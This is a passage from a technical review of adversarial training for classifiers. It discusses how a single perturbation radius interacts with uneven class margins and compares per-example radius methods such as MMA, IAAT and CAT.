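The same game also has a stable outcome, where neither side gains by changing its move and the learner puts no weight on those features. The oscillation therefore comes from refitting the model to perturbations that are out of date as soon as the model changes.

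In practice, training takes a small step after each attack instead of refitting. In region A only height matters, so a linear model has a single weight w. At ε = 0.5, the label times the attacked score is −0.4w when w is positive and −0.6|w| when w is negative. The loss grows as w moves away from zero in either direction, so the best weight is zero, as it was for Gaussian features with averages below ε. The model then gives every point in the region the same score. If it also has an adjustable threshold, it predicts whichever class is more common there.

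Small steps don't remove the oscillation completely. With the logistic loss, the slope is 0.2 just above zero and −0.3 just below it, so a constant learning rate keeps moving the weight back and forth across zero, and the predictions flip each time. If the learning rate shrinks, the weight settles. In this simple model, the same failure appears as oscillation at some learning rates and as collapse at others.

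Which regions a large ε harms depends on how flexible the model is. If a linear model must use one weight for both regions, and the regions contain equally many examples, the weight is zero only when ε exceeds the average margin, (0.1 + 1.0)/2 = 0.55. At ε = 0.5, the examples in region B keep the weight positive, so the model still classifies every clean point in region A correctly. At ε = 0.6, it fails in both regions, even though the margin in region B is 1.0. A flexible model fails in region A as soon as ε exceeds 0.1, but it can still classify region B correctly.

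### Simulations of PGD and TRADES

Pagliardini and colleagues trained models on two-dimensional data to test the effect of a single radius. In their Narrow Corridor dataset, the gap between the classes widens from the bottom left to the top right. Standard training gave a boundary that passed close to the training points. PGD and TRADES with a small enough ε placed the boundary badly at the wide end. When ε was too large only in a small area at the narrow end, both methods misclassified training points there.

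They repeated the experiment at ε = 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45, using ten attack steps of size 0.05 for every method. Ten steps can cover 0.5, so the attack can reach the limit at every radius tested.

No value in such a range works well, because the radius starts to do harm where the gap is narrow long before it is large enough to fix the boundary's position where the gap is wide. In a corridor that widens steadily from 0.2 to 4, no balls overlap at ε = 0.05. They overlap along about 3% of the corridor's length at ε = 0.15 and 18% at ε = 0.45. Even at 0.45, the boundary at the wide end can lie anywhere in a band 3.1 wide.

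A small radius can also be inadequate for a reason unrelated to uneven gaps. Pagliardini and colleagues used a second dataset, from earlier work on how neural networks tend to learn simple rules, in which one coordinate separates the classes perfectly but with a small margin. Neither PGD nor TRADES found the boundary with the largest margin, even at the largest ε that kept the labels correct. Some apparent sensitivity to the radius may therefore be a preference for simple boundaries.

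The two-region simulation is closer to the worked example. The gap between the classes is much smaller in one part of the data than in the other, and ε is too large for the narrow part. Pagliardini and colleagues first attacked a fixed classifier with PGD, which moved points across the boundary. They then trained with 15 attack steps of 0.05 and counted how often the model's prediction changed at each location in the plane during training. The counts showed large oscillations of the boundary. They reported this experiment only for PGD, so the evidence that TRADES fails comes from the corridor.

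A model combining a neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical method known for good uncertainty estimates, also could not classify data of this kind after PGD training at ε = 1. *On the Impact of Adversarial Training on Uncertainty Estimation* (Manunza, 2021) had reported similar results. PGD moved points to the wrong side of the boundary, and training on them distorted the boundary. Manunza is also an author of the later paper, so the two sets of results are not independent.

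These simulations confirm the mechanism, but they don't show how often it matters. Pagliardini and colleagues chose the large radii to break the label-preservation assumption, and they say that practitioners would not use such values. The failure is also easy to produce in two dimensions, because a point has few directions to move in and one of them leads straight to the other class. In an image with thousands of coordinates, the attack usually has many ways to raise the loss without making the image resemble another class. Pagliardini and colleagues argue that uneven gaps are more likely in real data, and offer a histogram of distances between CIFAR-10 images as support. They did not test whether the oscillations in their map also occur on images.

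### The smallest local radius

Adversarial training assumes that perturbations within ε do not change an example's true label, so a global ε can be no larger than the smallest safe radius of any region. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that this limit holds no matter how few examples that region contains.

This rule can greatly reduce robustness to larger attacks. Suppose region A holds 1% of the examples and region B holds 99%, with balanced classes in both. The rule gives ε = 0.1, which allows perfect clean accuracy. A test attack of radius 0.5 can then cause every example in region A to be misclassified, and the result in region B depends on where in its band the boundary settled. Overall robust accuracy could be anywhere from 49.5% to 99%. A flexible model trained at ε = 0.5 could misclassify all of region A, but it would guarantee at least 99% accuracy both with and without the attack.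 Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the 1% are. They might be near-duplicates that nobody needs to tell apart, or the rare cases the classifier was built to find.

Training may also struggle to reach the limit the rule sets. For linear models, Charles and colleagues prove that gradient descent with adversarial training reaches a margin of at least ε within a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − ε), where γ is the largest margin any linear classifier could have. The theorem requires ε to be below γ, and its bound on the number of steps grows without limit as ε approaches γ. In region A, γ is 0.1, so a radius slightly below 0.1 is better than 0.1 itself.

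Pagliardini and colleagues define a model's margin as the largest of its examples' margins, but the usual definition, which Charles and colleagues use, takes the smallest. In the worked example, a boundary at height 0 everywhere has a largest margin of 1.0 and a smallest margin of 0.1. If the boundary in region B moves down to −0.9, the largest margin rises to 1.9 because the upper class is now further away, even though the lower class is only 0.1 from the boundary. Taking the largest margin therefore gives a plainly worse boundary a better margin. The definition is probably a slip, since the rest of the argument treats a boundary midway between the classes as the best one.

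The usual definition also can't detect a badly placed boundary in the wide region, B. The smallest margin is 0.1 whether the boundary in that region is at 0 or at −0.9. The average doesn't change either, because the two classes' margins in region B add up to 2.0 wherever the boundary lies between them. Detecting the problem requires looking at the smallest margin in each region or at the margins of individual examples.

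They also say that a model trained at radius ε has its boundary at least ε/2 from every training point. If training succeeds, the distance is at least ε, because the model gives the right label everywhere within ε of each point. Charles and colleagues' theorem also gives ε for linear models. The factor of one half may come from the fact that ε can be at most half the gap between the classes before the ε-balls around opposite-class points overlap. With ε/2, the band in region B at ε = 0.1 would be 1.9 wide instead of 1.8, so the mistake makes the small radius look slightly weaker than it is but doesn't affect the argument.

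### What a fixed radius does to one example's margin

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) proves that the effect of a fixed ε on an example depends on whether ε is above or below the example's current margin. Early in training, that margin is often close to zero, even where the classes are far apart.

Their theorem uses a loss L equal to the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class. It is negative when the model is right and zero at the boundary. For model parameters θ and a loss level ρ, they define

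$$\varepsilon^*_\theta(\rho)=\min\{\lVert\delta\rVert : L(\delta,\theta)\ge\rho\}$$

which is the size of the smallest perturbation that raises the loss to ρ. At ρ = 0 this is the margin. Let ρ* be the worst loss within radius ε before a training update. If the update lowers that worst loss, the theorem says that the distance ε*(ρ*) stays the same or grows.

When ε equals the margin, ρ* is zero, so this distance equals the margin. When ε is smaller than the margin, the worst loss within the ball is negative, and a perturbation reaches that loss before it reaches the boundary, so the distance is a lower bound on the margin. When ε is larger than the margin, the worst loss is positive, and a perturbation reaches it only after crossing the boundary, so the distance is an upper bound. Training at a fixed radius therefore raises a lower bound on the margin for examples whose margins exceed ε and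 an upper bound for examples whose margins are below ε.

Raising an upper bound on the margin does not prevent the margin itself from shrinking. Suppose an example in region A has a margin of 0.1, is trained at ε = 0.5, and has a loss of 10(d − 0.1) after moving a distance d towards the boundary. The worst loss within the radius is 4. An update that changes the loss to 5(d − 0.05) reduces the worst loss to 2.25, which is an improvement under the training objective. The distance needed to reach a loss of 4 grows from 0.5 to 0.85, as the theorem implies, but the margin falls from 0.1 to 0.05.

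A margin larger than ε can also shrink, but not to ε or below. In region B, with a margin of 1.0 and a loss of 2(d − 1.0), the worst loss within 0.5 is −1. If an update changes the loss to 4(d − 0.9), the worst loss falls to −1.6 and the margin falls to 0.9. The margin stays above 0.5 because the worst loss within that radius is still negative, but examples in region A have no such lower limit.

The theorem assumes that the update lowers the worst loss on the given example. A real update averages over a batch and may lower the loss on one example while raising it on another. The usual cross-entropy loss adds a further approximation. Ding and colleagues argue that training with this loss approximately raises a lower bound when ε is no larger than a slightly stricter version of the margin, and that the connection disappears when ε is larger than the margin.

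They tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 by measuring the margins of 500 random training images after every epoch. They trained the model with PGD at an ℓ2 radius of 2.5, about five times the customary value. Some margins grew beyond 2.5, while others stayed near zero throughout. At the end, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% for a method that adapts the radius to each example. This matches the theorem, but most explanations would predict that such a large radius leaves many images with small margins.

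A second experiment distinguishes small margins from small gaps between classes. PGD training at an ℓ∞ radius of 24/255 gave a clean accuracy of 10.9% on ten classes, hardly better than guessing. When Ding and colleagues instead increased the radius steadily from zero to 24/255 over the first 50 epochs, clean accuracy was 58.4%, and accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 41.1%. At final radii of 8/255 and 16/255, the gradual increase made little difference.

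The failure at 24/255 was probably because ε was far above the model's initial margins, which had time to grow when ε was increased gradually. Overlapping balls can't explain the failure, because the smallest class separation Yang and colleagues found in CIFAR-10 is more than 48/255. A gradual increase would not work in region A at a final radius of 0.5, because no boundary there can give both classes a margin above 0.1.

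## How uneven margins are in real datasets

In a real dataset, the gaps between classes may vary from example to example, as in the corridor, or from direction to direction, as with the two bearing sensors. Either kind of variation could be harmless if the smallest gap is much wider than the perturbations people train with. Most published measurements address only one of these points, and most are for images.

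### Distance to the nearest image of another class

Pagliardini and colleagues offer a histogram for CIFAR-10 as evidence that the gap between classes varies across the input space. For each training image, they measured the Euclidean (ℓ2) distance to the closest image of a different class. The histogram shows that these distances vary, and the researchers conclude that a radius small enough to keep every label correct would leave the margin uncertain for a large share of the images.

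The histogram has one number per image, so it can show that separation differs between images but not that it differs between directions. It also measures ℓ2 distance, while the attacks are limited by ℓ∞ distance. The same ℓ2 distance can come from a large difference in one pixel value or from tiny differences in all of them, so the spread of ℓ2 distances doesn't give a range of suitable ℓ∞ radii.

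Some of the spread may also have little to do with classes. A smooth, low-contrast photograph tends to be closer to all other photographs than a busy one is, whatever they depict. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) plots the distance from 500 CIFAR-10 images to the nearest other training image of any class. Only a very small fraction had a near neighbour. Comparing this distance with the distance to the nearest image of another class, for each image, would show how much of the variation is specific to other classes, but neither paper does this.

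Zhang and colleagues needed the distances for a theorem that adversarial training of a wide enough two-layer network reaches a low loss under attack. They scale every example to length 1 and call the smallest distance between any two examples δ and the attack radius ρ. The required width grows as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent proportional to 1/(δ(δ − 2ρ)). At ρ = 0.05, this factor is about 0.7 for randomly placed points, which are typically 1.22 apart. If just one pair is 0.2 apart, the factor rises to 50 and the required width becomes impractically large. They suggest leaving out the few examples that are too close and accepting errors on them.

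### The smallest gaps and the usual radii

Yang and colleagues measured distances between classes in the ℓ∞ norm, which most attacks on these datasets use. The table compares the smallest distances with 2ε. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
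|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

At these radii, balls around images of different classes do not overlap in any of the four datasets. The smallest distance between training images of different classes is 18 times 2ε in Restricted ImageNet, more than three times 2ε in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1.5 times 2ε in SVHN. Doubling the radius to 16/255 would make some balls overlap in SVHN, but not in CIFAR-10. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) also uses measured ℓ∞ distances to choose a neighbourhood size. A size of 0.2 was always below the distance between classes, but convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 needed a size of 0.05 for clean results.

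The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images: two copies of the same image with different labels, and one very noisy image. With the two copies included, the smallest gap is zero, so keeping ε below half the smallest gap would rule out adversarial training. Yang and colleagues also found three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images in Restricted ImageNet. In both datasets, the closest examples were flaws in the data, and removing them makes more sense than shrinking the radius for every other image.

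At the usual radii, then, training on these datasets doesn't give the same point two labels, unlike in region A. But the radius may still be too small to determine where the boundary lies, as in region B.

### Small margins despite wide gaps

A trained model may have small margins even when the classes are well separated in the data. Every CIFAR-10 test image is at least 56/255 from the nearest training image of another class, but *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui et al., 2019) cites a robust accuracy of only 45.8% at 8/255 after PGD training. For more than half of the test images, then, the model either misclassifies the image or has its boundary within 8/255 of it, a seventh of the smallest distance to another class. The MMA Training experiments also found many near-zero margins on training images, though at an unusually large radius.

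Yang and colleagues proved that the gaps in the data don't force margins to be this small. Their classifier gives an input the class of its nearest example. If an example is at distance D from the nearest example of another class, its margin is at least D/2, because any shorter move leaves it closer to its own class. The margins adapt to the local gap without anyone choosing a radius. In the two-region example, this classifier would put the boundary at height 0 in both regions.

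However, the theorem relies on distances to every possible example of a class. With only a training set, the method becomes ordinary nearest-neighbour classification, and the proof doesn't guarantee that it will label new images correctly.

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, PGD training, TRADES and robust self-training gave the smoothest and most robust networks, but all three performed much better on training images than on test images, with and without an attack. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap for TRADES and robust self-training. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the loss of accuracy to current training methods rather than to a lack of space between the classes.

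The ℓ∞ distance may also overstate the useful space between classes, because it measures only the value in which two images differ most. In CIFAR-10, any two training images of different classes differ by at least 54/255 in one of their 3,072 values, but the other 3,071 could be identical. A network could tell two training images apart by memorising that one value, which might be useless for classifying new images.

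For the same reason, the gap between classes can vary by direction even when their ℓ∞ distance is large. In the earlier example with a narrow and a wide feature, the class averages are 2.0 apart in ℓ∞ distance, entirely because of the wide feature. That is five times 2ε at ε = 0.2, yet training at this radius removes the narrow feature completely.

### Margins by spatial frequency

Researchers have to restrict the attack to a few directions at a time to find out whether margins depend on direction. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020) does this with the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness across the image, and high frequencies are fine detail that alternates from pixel to pixel.

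They divided the frequencies into blocks running from low to high and looked within each block for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changed the network's prediction. They used DeepFool for this, an attack that repeatedly approximates the boundary as flat and moves towards it. PGD isn't suited to finding the smallest perturbation because it searches within a fixed radius. They allowed perturbed pixels to fall outside the valid range because they wanted to measure the boundary, not make realistic images.

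Measuring margins along badly chosen directions can hide most of the difference between them, as a test on artificial data shows. The inputs had 100 dimensions, and only one direction separated the classes. The median margin was 2.5 along that direction and 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace at right angles to it, but only 27.9 in a random subspace that could overlap with the informative direction. On real images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found no differences in margin when they used random directions instead of frequencies.

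Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large margins at high frequencies. To check that this came from the data and not the architecture, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks, and the pattern of margins largely reversed. On CIFAR-10, the margins were much more even across the spectrum, which the researchers took as a sign that the network used information at all frequencies.

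A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed had very large margins at high frequencies, and its accuracy on the original test images was only about three points lower than that of a network trained on the original images. The network trained on the original images classified only 27.45% of the filtered images correctly, so it did rely on fine detail, even though the other network could do almost as well without it.

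A large margin in these experiments means that the network is insensitive to a direction, which isn't the same as a wide gap between classes. The first bearing sensor separates the classes by ten units, whereas high frequencies in MNIST may barely separate the digits. Training with a uniform ε does no harm along directions that carry no information. The harm in the Gaussian calculations came from perturbing informative features with narrow gaps between classes, and a map of the network's margins can't identify those features on its own.

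### How adversarial training changes the margins

Adversarial training with ℓ2 attacks increased the margins on all three datasets, and the largest increase was at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the margins went from fairly even to very uneven. This surprised Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues because the perturbations used to train the CIFAR-10 network were almost entirely at low frequencies.

The example with a narrow and a wide feature suggests how this can happen. For an input at the class average, the standard classifier has a margin of 0.4 along the narrow feature and 2.0 along the wide one. The best classifier against an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.8 has margins of 4.1 and 1.05. Its margin along the narrow feature is about ten times the standard classifier's, although that feature accounts for only 6% of the attack's squared length. An ℓ2 attack on a linear classifier moves each feature in proportion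 to its weight, so when the classifier gives the narrow feature little weight, the attack moves it little. Fine detail in photographs usually has less contrast than broad shapes, so high frequencies could act like the narrow feature.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues give a different explanation, in which small shifts in the training points can make a network switch from one feature to another. In their test, the classes were slightly separated along one direction and formed widely spaced alternating bands along another. The network used the bands when the separation parameter was below 0.2. Above 0.5, it suddenly switched to the first direction, which was the simpler feature, even though the gaps between the bands were much wider.

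In one experiment, further training changed margins much more around some images than others. Researchers took a network trained on CIFAR-10, replaced 100 of its training images with adversarial versions, and trained it a little more. The distance to the boundary grew considerably around those 100 images, in the direction of the original perturbations. It changed much less around 1,000 images that they had left alone, and overall accuracy stayed at 90%.

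A model's margins are an unreliable guide to the gaps between classes in its data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training produced much of the unevenness in margins across frequencies. Using those margins to set a larger radius for high frequencies would partly reproduce the effects of the original uniform radius.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) searches for adversarial directions separately for each CIFAR-10 image instead of using fixed frequency bands. It measures distances to the boundary within the subspaces these directions span, for both standard and robust networks. The perturbations get longer as the number of adversarial dimensions grows, but less than proportionally. This suggests that many images have several fairly short routes to the boundary, so a description with one narrow and one wide direction may be too simple for neural networks.

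### Changing the images without changing the task

If the size of the gaps relative to ε matters, then stretching or shrinking the gaps should change robustness even when the images remain just as easy to classify. Ding, Lui and colleagues found this effect. They altered whole datasets while keeping the content recognisable, then trained and tested on the altered images, so the training and test data matched.

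They first show in theory why a classifier can have high clean accuracy but low robustness. Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed over a cube with 3,072 coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and the class depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 0.5. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 defeats a perfect classifier only when that coordinate is within 8/255 of 0.5, which happens for about 6.3% of inputs. An invertible transformation can turn this into a problem where the class depends on whether the average of all the coordinates exceeds 0.5. A perfect classifier still exists, but by their bound the same attack now defeats it on at least 91.7% of inputs, because the average of so many coordinates is almost always close to 0.5 and the attacker can shift all of them at once.

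Saturation, a transformation applied to CIFAR-10, moves pixel values away from mid-grey and towards 0 or 1 as its level rises. The original images have a saturation level of 2. At level 16, values of 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.09 and 0.91, while at level 1 they become 0.48 and 0.52. An attack of 8/255 could make 0.48 and 0.52 indistinguishable, but it could close only a small part of the gap between 0.09 and 0.91.

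Networks with standard training were almost as accurate at level 16 as on the original images. With PGD training, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.2% on the original images to 79.7% at level 16, while clean accuracy fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%. At level 1, robust accuracy was 33.0%.

Ordinary differences in exposure also affected adversarial training. Ding and colleagues brightened and darkened CIFAR-10 with gamma correction, which raises each pixel value to a fixed power. Accuracy after standard training hardly changed, but clean and robust accuracy after PGD training varied widely. Datasets of the same objects taken with different cameras could therefore need different radii.

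A dataset that is harder to classify can be easier to defend. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, standard training reached 92.7% accuracy and PGD training reached 65.3% accuracy under attack. When Ding and colleagues reduced the pictures to black-and-white outlines, standard accuracy fell to 88.3%, but accuracy under attack rose to 86.6%.

They tested two explanations for these differences. Saturated pixels are closer to 0 or 1, which leaves less valid room to perturb them, but letting the attack leave the valid range didn't produce the change they expected. Saturation also increases the distance between classes, which did correlate with robustness. But when they adjusted the contrast of several MNIST variants to give them all the same distance of 7.12, the share of predictions that withstood the attack still differed, at 91.3% for blurred digits, 94.6% for the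 original digits and 98.6% for digits in pure black and white.

The gaps at individual pixels may account for some of this. After the contrast adjustment, the black-and-white digits have pixel values of about 0.09 and 0.91, so a perturbation of 0.3 can't make a dark pixel look like a light one. Blurred digits have many intermediate values near their edges, where the same perturbation can erase the difference. This matches the Gaussian calculations, in which each feature's gap matters, but Ding and colleagues didn't measure the gaps pixel by pixel. Their experiments also don't separate the effect of wider gaps from that of more even ones, because saturation stretches differences near mid-grey and compresses those near black and white.

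### Tabular data

Pixels share a unit and a range, but each column in a table may hold a different kind of measurement, so there is more reason to expect class margins that vary by feature. Network traffic records, for example, contain byte counts, packet counts, durations and flags. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, rescales each feature to run from 0 to 1, then uses a single ε for all the features that the attacker can set.

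This scaling makes the radius depend on extreme values. Suppose most connections in a dataset send a few thousand bytes, but one sends a billion. With ε = 0.01, an attacker may add ten million bytes to any connection, far more than almost all of them contain. If durations run from 0 to 100 seconds, the same ε allows a change of only one second. Removing the one huge transfer could shrink the byte limit by orders of magnitude without changing the duration limit. Dividing by the standard deviation instead would reduce this problem but not remove it, because outliers inflate the standard deviation too.

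Attackers also can't change every feature. NSL-KDD, a dataset of normal and malicious network connections, has 41 features. By Li's classification, an attacker can set 20 of them directly and influence nine indirectly, but has no control over the remaining 12, such as the number of bytes the other computer sends back. The sensible radius for those 12 is zero, however far apart the classes are. In RT-IoT2022, a more recent dataset, the attacker can directly set only 27 of 83 features.

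Correlations between features also limit which perturbations are realistic. If a connection sends ten packets and 5,000 bytes in total, the mean packet size has to be 500 bytes. Perturbing the three numbers separately gives impossible records, and so does changing the packet count to a fraction such as 10.4. Li lists both problems as limitations of the method. Most of the records in a box of allowed perturbations around such a record are impossible, and training on them may reduce accuracy without protecting against any real attack.

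Li compares attacks but doesn't measure the gap between classes on each feature. The argument that gaps in these data vary by direction is therefore based on differences in units, scales and control, without distance measurements like those that exist for images.

### What happens as the radius grows

The simplest way to see how much the perturbation radius ε matters is to train at several radii and compare the results. In *SORA*, raising the radius for N-FGSM training on CIFAR-10 from 4/255 to 16/255 lowers clean accuracy and reduces accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 66.4% to 29.2%.

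The robust accuracies make sense only if the test radius grew with the training radius. The first model's 66.4% is about 20 points above the 45.8% for PGD training at 8/255, so the attack on it was probably weaker than 8/255. A model trained at 16/255 that classifies 61.2% of clean images correctly should withstand a 4/255 attack on far more than 29.2% of all images. The 37-point fall in robust accuracy therefore reflects both a change in the model and a harder test. The 26-point fall in clean accuracy doesn't depend on the test radius.

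Neither fall shows that uneven gaps are the cause. With only the wide feature from the Gaussian example, and so only one gap, robust accuracy at a matching test radius still falls from 93.3% at a radius of 0.25 to 69.1% at 0.75. Clean accuracy stays the same in this case, so the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 needs another explanation. Features with narrow gaps are one possibility, but a network that is too small, too few training images or a poor training schedule could have the same effect. In the MMA Training experiments, increasing the radius gradually prevented most of the loss at 24/255 without changing the gaps in the data.

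The single-step attacks used in N-FGSM and other fast training methods can also fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which a network withstands the one-step attack it was trained on but has almost no resistance to stronger attacks. *SORA* describes a network trained this way at 8/255 that did well against one-step attacks at 6/255 but much worse at 2/255. In that case, the response to ε comes from the network's distorted loss surface and can't show where the classes are close together.

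These causes are easy to confuse in medical images. PathMNIST contains small images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, and TissueMNIST contains images of kidney cells in eight. *SORA* attributes the difficulty of training robust networks on them to finer textures, unequal class sizes and shorter distances between classes than in CIFAR-10. Its illustration of this shows sample images and perturbations, not measured distances. For TissueMNIST, the paper lowers the radius to 3/255 to keep the perturbations imperceptible and the labels correct.

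On PathMNIST at a radius of 8/255, N-FGSM reached only 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, while SORA reached 35.5% with the same data and radius. The gaps between classes therefore allow an accuracy of at least 35.5%, so most of N-FGSM's failure must come from how it trains rather than from a radius too large for the data.

A direct test would keep the task, the network and the average gap fixed, vary how uneven the gaps are, and check whether more uneven gaps make accuracy more sensitive to ε. Nobody appears to have run this experiment on real data. Theory gives some reason to expect direction to matter. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the unavoidable loss in performance from an attack depends on the direction in which the problem is least smooth, even when the data distribution is known. The paper leaves open whether this helps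 explain the directional sensitivity of neural networks.

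## Setting a radius for each training example

If the gap between classes varies across the input space, the simplest remedy is to give each training example its own radius ε_i. The training objective then becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon_i} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

Ideally, ε_i would be the largest radius at which no perturbation changes the true class. Nobody knows that radius for a photograph, so the methods use a measurable substitute, usually the distance to the current model's decision boundary or the model's confidence in its answer.

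### Growing and shrinking the radius

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) introduces IAAT, a method that stores a radius for every training image and adjusts it once per epoch. Suppose the stored radius is 6/255 and the step γ is 1/255. IAAT first runs PGD at 7/255. If the model still classifies the image correctly, the candidate radius is 7/255. Otherwise, IAAT runs PGD again at 6/255, and the candidate is 6/255 if this attack fails or 5/255 if it succeeds. IAAT then moves the stored radius a fraction β of the way to the candidate, so with β = 0.1 a change of 1/255 becomes 0.1/255.

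A final attack at the chosen radius produces the training example, so each image needs two or three attacks instead of one. Images that the model already misclassifies go into training unperturbed.

A newly initialised network classifies at chance level, so nearly every attack succeeds and the radii would shrink rapidly. IAAT therefore begins with a warm-up at a uniform radius, usually ten epochs on CIFAR-10. With ResNet-18, skipping the warm-up raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 89.6% but lowered accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 41.2% to 38.1%.

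Balaji and colleagues justify the method by saying that, at common radii, the balls around images of different classes overlap. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured contradict this for CIFAR-10 training images. The example Balaji and colleagues give is a bird that a perturbation of 8/255 can turn into something like a deer. Since the deer images are not in the training set, the example shows that a perturbation can change an image's correct label, rather than that the balls around training images overlap. The images that ended up with small radii did tend to be ambiguous, and a perturbation of 16/255 turned them into what looked like another class.

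A smaller average radius raises clean accuracy by itself, so a fair test of IAAT compares it with uniform training at several radii. Balaji and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, at every radius from 1/255 to 8/255. IAAT gave a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than uniform training at any of these radii.

Their ImageNet results are harder to interpret because the only adversarially trained baseline used a radius of 16/255. With a ResNet-50 network, IAAT raised clean accuracy from 51.0% to 62.7%. Under attack, it was more accurate than the baseline at 8/255 (54.6% versus 49.1%) but less accurate at 16/255 (22.7% versus 35.8%). Training with a smaller uniform radius might have produced similar results.

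### Searching for the boundary

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, the method that Ding and colleagues propose, measures the distance to the boundary directly instead of approaching it in small steps. It minimises

$$\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\max\{0,\ d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\}\ +\ \beta\sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}J_\theta(x_j,y_j)$$

Here d_θ is the margin of a correctly classified example, and J_θ is an ordinary loss on the misclassified ones. The constant β balances the two terms and is unrelated to the smoothing constant in IAAT. The first term is a hinge that rewards a larger margin up to d_max, after which the example no longer contributes.

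A neural network's margins have no simple formula, so it isn't obvious how to increase them by gradient descent. Ding and colleagues prove that lowering the loss at the nearest point of the boundary, which they call the shortest successful perturbation, is enough. The true class and its closest rival have equal scores at that point, so a small update that favours the true class there moves the boundary away from the example.

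Finding the nearest point exactly is intractable, so MMA approximates it. It first runs a PGD attack at the length stored from the previous visit to that example. It then uses bisection along the same direction to find the crossing point, searching shorter lengths if the attack succeeded and longer ones if it failed. MMA stores the new length and trains on the crossing point if that length is below d_max. Each bisection step needs another prediction from the network, but not another gradient.

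Training on these points alone made the loss so flat around the examples that good perturbations became hard to find with PGD. Ding and colleagues therefore give the ordinary loss on clean examples a weight of one third in the final objective.

MMA still requires choosing d_max, but clean accuracy depends on it much less than on a uniform ε. On CIFAR-10, raising d_max from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.4%, while raising ε from 8/255 to 16/255 in uniform PGD training lowered it from 85.1% to 68.9%. These results don't depend on the strength of the test attack, because clean accuracy is measured without one. But a method could also keep its clean accuracy by failing to become robust, so the comparison needs reliable robust accuracies too.

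### Softening the labels

Customized adversarial training (*CAT*; Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) combines a less computationally demanding way of adjusting the radius with a change to the labels. Each example's radius, ε_i, starts at zero. Each time the example comes up in training, PGD attacks it at radius ε_i + η, where η is 0.005, or about 1.3/255. If the attack fails, ε_i increases to that radius; otherwise it stays the same. Training uses the adversarial example from the same attack, so CAT needs no more attacks than ordinary adversarial training.

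The radii have an upper limit of 8/255, which an example reaches after resisting seven attacks. Unlike in IAAT, a radius never shrinks, even if later training brings the boundary closer to the example.

Cheng and colleagues also argue that a model should be less certain about a perturbed input. If a perturbation takes an example exactly to the boundary between two classes, a perfect model would give each class a probability of one half. CAT therefore replaces the label y_i with

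$$\tilde y_i=(1-c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i+c\,\varepsilon_i\,u$$

where u is a random set of class probabilities. With their setting of c = 10, an example at the upper limit keeps an average of about 72% on its own class.

This formula doesn't quite match the argument for it, because the label depends on the length of the perturbation and not on how close the perturbed point is to the boundary. In the two-region example, suppose c is 1, the upper limit is 0.5 and u gives each class one half. An example in region A has a radius of 0.1. Its perturbed point lies on the boundary, but its label still gives 95% to its own class. In region B, the perturbed point is 0.5 short of the boundary, and the label gives only 75% to the example's own class.

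Cheng and colleagues also offer evidence that a large uniform radius widens the generalization gap, the difference between accuracy on training and test data. They trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 at radii of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, then attacked all three models at a radius of 0.01. Robust accuracy on the training set was above 99% for every model, but on the test set it fell from 69.8% to 69.1% and then 66.0% as the training radius increased, so the gap grew from 30.2 to 33.1 percentage points.

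The effect is modest and comes from three models, but it shows that fitting the training data under attack doesn't prove the radius was suitable. A second measurement fits their explanation less well. They used the product of the network's weight norms as a rough measure of its complexity, and the model trained at 0.03 had the lowest value of the three. CAT's value was even lower.

CAT's large gain in robust accuracy came from combining adaptive radii with softened labels. When Cheng and colleagues used either one without the other, robust accuracy was not much better than with standard adversarial training.

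### Radii from the model's confidence

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, avoid searching altogether. Their main rule is

$$\varepsilon_i=\varepsilon\,e^{\alpha\,m_i}$$

where ε is 8/255 and m_i is the model's probability for the true class minus its highest probability for any other class. For standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 they set α to 0.58. An example that the model classifies correctly with complete confidence then gets a radius of 14.3/255. A tie between two classes gives 8/255, and a completely confident mistake gives 4.5/255. The rule needs only the model's prediction on the clean example.

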